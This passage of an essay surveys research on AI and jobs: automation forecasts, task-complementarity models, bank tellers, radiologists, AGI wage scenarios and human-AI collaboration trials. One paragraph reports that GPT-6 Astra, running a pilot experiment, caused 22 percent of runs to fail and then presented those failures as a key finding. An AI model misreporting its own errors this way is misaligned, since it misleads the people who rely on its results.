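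However, we can infer little about pay from this reply. Suppose an AI system can draft a contract for £1 and conduct a negotiation for £50. A lawyer needs four hours for the contract and two for the negotiation. Her relative advantage is in negotiating, so she stops drafting. But if clients consider the AI just as good, none will pay her more than £50 for a negotiation, or £25 an hour. If the AI's price for a negotiation falls to £10, she can earn at most £5 an hour.

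### Tests of the 47 percent

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate drew the opposite criticism, that it exaggerated what machines could do. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that people in the same occupation do different mixes of tasks, so a machine that could replace one accountant might not replace another. Using an international survey in which workers report what they do, they estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation and calculated a new probability for each worker. They concluded in 2017 that only 9 percent of American jobs were at risk.

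Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, report this result but doubt that differences between workers explain it. The survey data sort people into only 39 broad groups of occupations and cover a limited set of tasks, which blurs the differences between occupations. For example, a group might contain equal numbers of workers in an occupation with an automation probability of 0.95 and in one with a probability of 0.05. If the data do not distinguish the two occupations, everyone gets a probability of about 0.5, and nobody passes Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7. The 9 percent is therefore not simply a corrected version of the 47 percent, and it also depends on Frey and Osborne's original judgements, because Arntz and her co-authors started from their probabilities.

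Coelli and Borland's own critique focuses mainly on those judgements. The researchers at Frey and Osborne's workshop labelled 37 of the 70 sample occupations fully automatable, including accountants and auditors, whose listed tasks include interviewing staff and designing record-keeping systems. The question they answered assumed that large amounts of data were available, but gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations they labelled automatable, 12 scored average or above for gathering information.

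Taxi drivers were also on the list of automatable jobs. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne considered work that depends on complex perception relatively safe, partly because a driverless car's mistakes can kill people. In 2013 they had therefore overestimated how safe writing and programming were from automation and underestimated, at least for the next decade, how safe driving was.

Machine learning could not correct weak labels, since a classifier trained on 70 judgements extends their errors to the other occupations. It also made the results look more clear-cut than they were. Most of the 702 probabilities lie close to zero or one, which Frey and Osborne interpreted as two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think the pattern much more likely comes from the type of statistical model and the nearly even split in the labels. The high-risk share also depends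 heavily on the cut-off. With Coelli and Borland's employment data, it is 64 percent at 0.5, 48 percent at 0.7 and 31 percent at 0.9.

Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent and the others by 10.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the full range of probabilities, moving from zero to one was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, a statistically significant result. But the difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the 2003 paper's categories. Routine cognitive jobs grew by only about 1 percent, while the other three types grew by 11 or 12 percent. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had placed at high risk, nearly doubled to more than 2 million.

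Over those five years, the older categories predicted employment better than the 2013 scores, even though machines could already do some of the tasks classed as safe. Employers may keep using machines mainly for routine work long after engineers have shown that the machines can do more. The comparison is a fair test of whether the scores improved on the older categories. It is a weaker test of what machines could do, because Frey and Osborne did not set out to forecast employment and the period ended before generative AI became widely available.

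### What AI could do in late 2026

Researchers can now test AI on actual tasks instead of asking experts to guess from job descriptions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

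The trend in time horizons is more certain than the exact numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

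A 27-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do three days of any job. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that, at a success rate of 80 percent, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work inside Google. His comparison converts one set of scores into another, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

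Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work and graded them by the standard it expects of staff. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

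In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and her co-authors note that work of this quality can be useful, but a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. They had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch has since partly automated that step.

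### Checkable and open-ended tasks

These results suggest that the boundary of what machines can do now depends on whether people can recognise a good result, rather than on whether they can state the method for producing it. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to open-ended tasks, where success is ill-defined or takes years to become clear.

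| Task | Can people state the method? | Can people check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a column of figures | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a move in Go | Only partly | Yes, by playing the game to the end |
| Choosing a research direction | No | Perhaps, years later |

METR's newer tests fit this pattern. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are already improving at tasks like these. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch's chart-making task also involved some judgement, and a model learned to do it well enough.

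It is also hard to tell how quickly models are improving at open-ended work, because evaluators, like developers, have difficulty scoring it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Measured progress may therefore be slow partly because the work is hard to score.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. This is close to Polanyi's argument about tacit knowledge, applied to whole processes instead of single skills. His prediction may hold for longer, since a company has to specify a task before it can delegate it, though AI might also learn to specify tasks.

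### A wrong list or a wrong theory?

The failed predictions show that economists misjudged which tasks machines could do, but not that they were wrong about complementarity, the idea that the remaining tasks become more valuable when machines do the others. For example, a driverless taxi disproves the claim that driving is safe from automation, but it is not evidence about whether cheaper driving makes a dispatcher's work more valuable.

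Frey and Osborne put software engineering at low risk of automation in 2013, but AI now writes close to 100 percent of the code at many companies, according to Narayanan. Those companies still need engineers, and he reports that they release software only moderately faster than before. Coding was evidently not safe from automation, but the rest of the job still limits output, as the 2003 model would predict if coding and the other tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Showing whether the rest of engineers' work has become more valuable would require evidence on their pay and employment.

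The list of tasks machines cannot do still matters to workers, even if the theory is right. Susskind argues that economists' optimism depended on there being many tasks that displaced workers could move to. As machines take over more of these tasks, complementarity can raise the value of fewer kinds of work, and more people may have to compete for that work.

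## Can automating part of a job raise the value of the rest?

Automating part of a job may make the rest more valuable, even if machines can eventually learn any single task. Some economists now base the case for complementarity on how the tasks in a job fit together, rather than on a list of tasks that machines cannot do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in May 2026 when he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers what this could mean for lawyers. They might spend the time they save on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

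### When the qualities of tasks multiply

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's O-ring model to a single worker's job. The job's output is the product of the qualities of all its tasks, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the rest. The worker has a fixed number of hours and does a task better the more time she spends on it. If the firm rents a machine for one task, she can spend more time on the others. Gans calls this the focus mechanism.

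Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step. A worker with h hours and n tasks divides her time equally, and each task has a quality of a × h/n, where a is her productivity. If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, output becomes:

θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has three hours for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. If she gives each task one hour, output is 1. If a machine does one task at quality 1, she can give 1.5 hours to each of the others, and output rises to 2.25. The machine is no better at its task than she was, so the whole gain comes from her extra time on the other two. Output rises even if the machine is worse than she was, as long as its quality is above about 0.44. At 0.4, output falls to 0.9.

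| Quality of the machines | No machines | One task automated | Two tasks automated | All three automated, no worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.75 | 27 | 27 |

With machines of quality 1, the firm makes 3 units if it keeps the worker for the last task and 1 unit if it doesn't. She adds 2 units, which is more than she produced before any automation. At quality 2 she adds 4. At quality 3 she adds nothing, because the machines produce 27 units with or without her. In this example, better machines raise the worker's value for a while and then eliminate it, even though each machine improves smoothly. One reader of Imas's essay warned white-collar workers to expect their value to rise like this and then suddenly disappear.

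Firms may also adopt machines in groups. If each machine of quality 2 costs as much as 5 units of output, automating one task is not worthwhile, because it adds only 3.5 units. Automating two tasks adds 11 units at a cost of 10. Someone who considered each task separately would conclude that the firm should automate nothing. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks are complements, such task-by-task reasoning usually errs in the other direction, by overstating how many workers machines will displace.

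The number of tasks in a job also affects whether a firm tries to automate one of them. Suppose a haulage company employs 200 drivers at $60,000 a year and could automate a task for $10 million. If that task is the whole job, the company saves $12 million a year and recovers its money in ten months. If it is one of 20 equally long tasks, the company saves at most $600,000 a year in drivers' time and takes almost 17 years to recover its money. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, who do at least seven or eight different kinds of work. About 3 million Americans work as lorry drivers. The argument applies less to those who also load goods, inspect the vehicle and deal with customers.

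The order of tasks may matter as well as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also uses the O-ring idea, but emphasises where the automated tasks fall in a workflow. If AI can do the first three steps of a report, for instance, a person may need to step in only once, at the end, whereas if it can do the first, third and fifth, someone has to take over after each.

The O-ring model's most questionable assumption is that quality keeps improving as a worker spends more time on a task. A lawyer may well think of a better strategy if she has all day, but an accountant who has already added up the figures correctly cannot improve the result by spending longer on it. If quality in the example could never exceed 1, automating one task would leave output at 1 and save an hour of work. The worker could use that hour to serve another customer, but the effect on jobs would then depend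 on demand.

Even where output per worker rises, the worker may not receive the gain. Gans and Goldfarb show that labour income can rise under partial automation, but a firm has little reason to pay more if many other people could do the remaining tasks. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), several groups of workers differ in how well they perform two tasks, and automating one task can lower the marginal cost of having people do the other, though it can also raise it.

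### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay depends on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. In their model, a worker can do any task at or below her level of expertise, and she must do every task in her occupation that machines do not. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation, so automating it lets more people in and lowers pay. Automating easier tasks leaves workers more time for the hard ones, and pay rises.

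Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose work was largely routine in 1980. Computers took over much of both jobs, but with opposite results.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Mostly inexpert tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly expert tasks, such as flagging items priced below a government minimum |
| Work that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
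| Employment, 1980 to 2018 | From 1.62 million to 1.11 million | From 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | From $13.07 to $18.17 | From $14.30 to $12.43 |

To see whether the pattern was general, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in thousands of written task descriptions by the words they contained. They counted a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and, where it does occur, usually belongs to a particular field, such as plumbing or ornithology. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks that meant the same thing in different words. They classed unmatched tasks from 1977 as having disappeared from the occupation and those from 2018 as new to it.

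Across 303 US occupations, a rise in expertise of one standard deviation went with an 18 percent rise in pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a 5.1 percent fall in employment. When an occupation's set of tasks grew by 10 percent, pay rose by about 3.3 percent and employment also rose, by 14 percent. Gaining expertise therefore resembles a fall in the supply of people who can do the occupation's work, while gaining tasks resembles a rise in demand for that work.

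These results help explain a puzzle that Mishel and his co-authors raised about the routine-task argument. Pay did not fall consistently in occupations that lost routine work, even though employment did. Autor and Thompson estimate that half of all listed tasks in 1977 were routine, as were two thirds of those that later disappeared. Pay fell relative to other occupations where the routine tasks were the expert part of the job, and rose where they were the inexpert part.

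The evidence on employment is weaker. When Autor and Thompson used each occupation's routine tasks in 1977 to predict how its employment would change, the expected link was statistically significant only after they excluded four occupations that had nearly collapsed, including telephone operators. The model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do, and telephone operators are a counterexample.

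The rise in accounting clerks' average pay also has other possible explanations. Businesses may have needed only so much bookkeeping, a possibility that Autor and Thompson acknowledge but that their model excludes by assuming elastic demand. If employers then kept their best clerks, average pay would have risen without any clerk getting a raise. The data were not precise enough to distinguish raises for the same people from a change in who held the jobs.

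A rise in pay caused by a smaller pool of qualified workers also differs from complementarity as economists usually define it. If fewer people can do the job, employers may pay more per hour without wanting more hours. The accounting clerks who remained did better, but the occupation lost half a million jobs.

The two theories can make different predictions about the same machine. Suppose it takes over the most difficult of a worker's three tasks. In the O-ring model, she does the other two better and may earn more. In Autor and Thompson's model, people who could never do the difficult task can now compete with her. Thompson told MIT Sloan that this happened to taxi drivers, who are also Frey's example. But in another occupation, few people may specialise in the two remaining tasks, and the gain from focusing on them could then be larger than the loss from competition.

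### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Economists often cite Bessen's work as evidence that partial automation can add jobs. Weaving jobs grew in the nineteenth century even though machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, according to an article published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. If machines had taken over the rest, no weaving jobs would have remained, however much cloth people bought.

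Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, similarly found that US occupations that used computers had grown faster than others since 1980, even when their work was highly routine. However, they grew partly at the expense of other occupations. Employers may also buy computers for an occupation because it is growing, so the association alone does not show that computers created the jobs.

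Bank tellers are the best-known case, and their history up to about 2010 fits the O-ring argument well. As cash machines took over routine transactions, banks came to value tellers as salespeople who could form relationships with customers and interest them in loans, credit cards and investments. Autor notes that a teller who could count money but not do this "relationship banking" was unlikely to do well. This change in tellers' work, together with the growth in branches, helps explain why there were slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980.

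Then the trend reversed. The number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in about 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010 and that job advertisements have fallen by almost two thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a 13 percent decline to 294,500 by 2035.

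Like Frey, the Bureau attributes much of the decline to online banking. Tellers cannot sell loans to customers who never visit a branch. The O-ring model, like the older task models, does not cover this case because it assumes that the firm still wants the product that the tasks combine to make.

Newer machines are also taking over more of the work inside branches, such as issuing debit cards and detecting counterfeit notes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects these machines to let tellers concentrate on the most complex customer service and, as a result, to reduce demand for tellers. The focus mechanism may be making tellers' work more valuable, but demand in this market is not growing, so banks need fewer tellers.

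The evidence from tellers is harder to interpret when it comes to expertise. Autor and Thompson left them out of the test on routine work because all the teller tasks listed in 1977 were routine, so removing routine tasks would have left nothing to measure. Banks did give tellers new work, but the median teller earned $43,030 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all US workers, so relationship banking has not made the occupation well paid.

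### Radiologists

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than they did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that demand for radiologists has grown since then, even though AI is now common in medical imaging. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 products that US regulators have cleared. It also calls the shortage of radiologists a "crisis", and patients at some hospitals and imaging centres have waited more than a month.

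Radiologists look for abnormalities on a scan, compare the scan with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, tell other doctors what they have found and sign the report. In the O-ring account, software that sorts routine scans gives them more time for difficult ones and for consultation. Whether AI help also makes their readings more accurate is a separate question.

The shortage of radiologists suggests that employers want more of them than they can hire, which a count of people in the job could not show. If AI were already replacing many radiologists, the shortage should have eased. But an ageing population needs more scans, which would have increased demand even without AI. The shortage is therefore strong evidence against Hinton's forecast but much weaker evidence that AI complements radiologists.

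Reading images is one of the most expert parts of a radiologist's job. Autor and Thompson's model would predict lower pay and easier entry if AI took it over completely. Radiology has not yet been a fair test of that prediction, because radiologists still interpret scans and sign the reports, and still need medical training to do so.

Gans expects hospitals to redesign the radiologist's job if AI reads more of the images. They could create a broad role in which a doctor advises colleagues and oversees the AI model, or split the work between a senior clinician and a specialist who monitors the model. A skill that once earned radiologists their high pay could become unnecessary, and one that used to matter little could become central. Different people might then do well in the job, even if the number of people called radiologists hardly changed.

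### When machines can do every task

Partial automation helps workers only while some task still requires people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine what happens as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which it can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, which tends to lower wages. But as machines and other capital accumulate, the remaining human work becomes scarcer by comparison, which tends to raise wages.

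In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if human tasks have no upper limit of complexity and automation is slow enough. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They illustrate this collapse with two scenarios, one in which full automation takes 20 years and one in which it takes five. Wages can also fall earlier, if tasks become automatable faster than firms can build the machines to do them.

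A much simpler economy shows why. It has 100 workers and ten tasks, and its output equals the amount done of the task it does least. Each worker or machine supplies one unit of one task, and people can do any of the ten.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 180 | 28 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.1 |
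| 10 | 10,000 | 1,010 | 0.1 |

At first, workers are the bottleneck because they must cover five tasks, with 20 people on each, while some machines stand idle. Workers therefore receive all the income. When machines become able to do four more tasks, output rises but pay halves, because machines can now do work that used to need people. If firms then build enough machines, the tenth task, which only people can do, becomes the bottleneck. All 100 workers do it, and pay rises to five times its original level. Once machines can do that task too, a worker is worth no more than a machine, and building more machines no longer raises pay. In a real economy, firms could substitute more easily between tasks, so the changes would be less abrupt.

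Pascual Restrepo (2025) studies the last stage in *We Won't Be Missed*. He assumes computing power can do all economically valuable work, and divides that work into bottleneck work, which is essential for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

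In the last row of the table, workers receive 10 of the 1,010 units of output, or about 1 percent. If they all stopped working, output would fall only to 1,000. Their pay has stopped growing but has not fallen to zero. In Restrepo's model too, workers need not be poorer than before when their share of income falls, but they no longer share in further growth unless they own some of the machines or receive income in another way.

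Even if AI could do their jobs, workers could still earn good wages if computing power were scarce and had more valuable uses. Suppose an hour of legal work needs computing power that a drug company would rent for $200. A client who wants an AI lawyer has to pay at least that much, so a human lawyer who does equally good work can charge up to $200 an hour. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is consistent with Restrepo's result about wages. But it protects wages only as long as computing power is expensive relative to the work it can do.

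Machines may take a long time to learn the last few tasks in a job, or may never do them cheaply enough. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches this conclusion because each further gain in AI accuracy needs a larger increase in resources. Going from partial to full automation can therefore cost orders of magnitude more than the partial automation did, in which case firms would do best to keep people for the hardest part of a task indefinitely. However, the estimates are for computer vision, and better methods could reduce the cost of the last step.

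The complementarity that makes the remaining human tasks valuable also gives firms a reason to automate them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, firms direct more capital to the tasks with little data, because those tasks limit output. In the model, automation keeps advancing and capital owners' share of income grows.

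Korinek and Suh add that a bottleneck helps workers only if labor is the scarce resource. If growth depends on land or minerals in fixed supply, the owners of those resources gain, and wages can fall further.

**Demand for human service.** Some customers may prefer a human priest, therapist or musician, for example, even when a machine is just as capable, and no improvement in the machine would change that.

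Such preferences could raise wages substantially. Suppose the 10,000 machines in the last row of the table produce 1,000 units by themselves, and everyone spends a tenth of their income on services that only people can provide. Workers then receive about 111 of the 1,111 units of total income. That is about 1.1 units per worker, or 11 times the income from each machine. Their pay also grows with the economy.

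This depends on people continuing to spend a tenth of their income on human services as machine-made alternatives become cheaper. Autor similarly argues that sectors with slow productivity growth can keep gaining employment as others advance only if the elasticity of substitution between their products and those of the other sectors is no more than one. A concert audience may insist on a human pianist, but many people who prefer a human accountant would probably accept a machine for a hundredth of the price.

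## Do people and generative AI do better together than either alone?

People usually do better work with generative AI than without it. But when researchers test the AI by itself, it often does better than the person and the AI together. Most experiments leave out the AI-only test, so they can't be used to tell whether the person adds anything.

If the law requires a doctor to sign a report, a hospital gains whenever AI makes the doctor more accurate. But if the hospital may use the AI alone, and the AI does better without the doctor, it has less reason to pay for the doctor's time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore uses "synergy" only for a pair that beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

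### Customer support with an AI assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by online chat. Their employer, a large software company, introduced a GPT-3 assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Only two people trained agents to use it, so agents got access at different times. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues who were still waiting.

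With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, or about 2.3 instead of 2. A simpler comparison showed a 24 percent gain, but the agents who got the assistant were already faster. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

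The developers trained the assistant on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. Good agents, for example, ask more questions before they offer a solution, and beginners could pick up such habits from the assistant's suggestions. Some agents seem to have learned these habits permanently. When the system broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

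*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best agents.

Two trials from 2023 had already made large gains from AI seem likely. In one, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had 453 professionals write press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40 percent faster and got grades about 18 percent higher, according to the review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025). In the other, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4, which improved their answers on some tasks but could make them worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities. Developers have since replaced both models with much stronger ones.

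Across the experiments in the review, AI raised productivity by roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled settings and 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which may partly explain why the gains look larger in controlled settings.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment with 16 programmers who knew their open-source projects well, having worked on them for five years on average. The programmers chose 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

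By contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. The researchers assigned the task, whereas METR's programmers worked on code they already knew very well, where AI could help less.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that programmers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the first group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the recruits.

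The second trial probably understates the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people who valued their time highly. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026 but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

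People report much larger gains when asked directly. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Records of how people use AI can also be misleading. A researcher at METR (2026) estimated from 5,305 transcripts that seven technical staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with a coding agent, but believes their true productivity gain was substantially lower. Suppose an engineer spends one hour getting an agent to build a chart that would have taken her ten hours by hand. She has saved nine hours only if she would otherwise have built it herself. If she wouldn't have, she has spent an hour and gained only whatever the chart is worth.

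### When the pair does worse than the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, though few used generative AI. The researchers compared the three using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores typically vary.

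On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74 percent of people without it. But the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two working alone, which is usually considered a small difference. This comparison is demanding because an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better at a task.

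Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27) when people had to choose between fixed options, such as whether a review was fake, but slightly better (+0.19) when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the gap between the two types of task is statistically significant. The gap may exist because creative work is easier to divide. A person can supply the idea for a picture and let the AI fill in the details, whereas in most of the decision experiments the AI and the person each made the whole decision.

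Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only small samples of that work. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits from AI help, so the 0.53 may be too high.

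*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and his co-authors in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 74 percent for doctors without GPT-4 and 76 percent for doctors with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

### Misjudging when to trust the AI

A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the person accepts the AI's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, which used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for both.

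| Percentage correct | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 88 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | 95 |

The last column estimates how well the pair could do if people always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's, assuming that the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated. People came close to this with birds, but with hotel reviews they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Across all the experiments in their 2024 paper, pairs gained 0.46 over the better of the two when the person was better alone, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

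In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays and compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. For some X-rays, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, or both. The AI was an image classifier, not a generative model, and was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history did. The AI's estimates made the radiologists more accurate when the estimates were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain.

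The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they wrongly treated the two as independent evidence. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray puts the probability at 80 percent. The AI also estimates 80 percent. If the two estimates were independent, their odds of 4 to 1 would multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the probability is still 80 percent.

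Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist do worse than with no AI at all, whereas giving the AI too little weight would only waste some of its help. The authors calculate that a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

People may also trust themselves too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. Participants gave the AI's advice about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgement. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the other statements to people. Also showing those people the AI's estimate made almost no difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) similarly found that participants held on to their first assessments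 even though the AI was often more accurate.

Andrew Caplin and his co-authors ran an experiment, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, in which participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Among equally able participants, those who best understood when they were likely to be right gained the most from AI.

### Conversation, shared work and stronger models

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found that people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The analysis covered 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o alone got 71 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, got 39 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points,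 and working with Llama raised them by an estimated 16. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself.

Riedl and Weidmann believe that conversation made the difference. They applied the same method to an older experiment in which people received an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. But the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not be the whole explanation.

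Combining people's answers with those of AI models can improve accuracy without anyone having to decide when to trust the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

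Stronger models make fewer mistakes for a person to correct. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of an AI's answers, corrects half the mistakes and overrules 4 percent of the correct answers.

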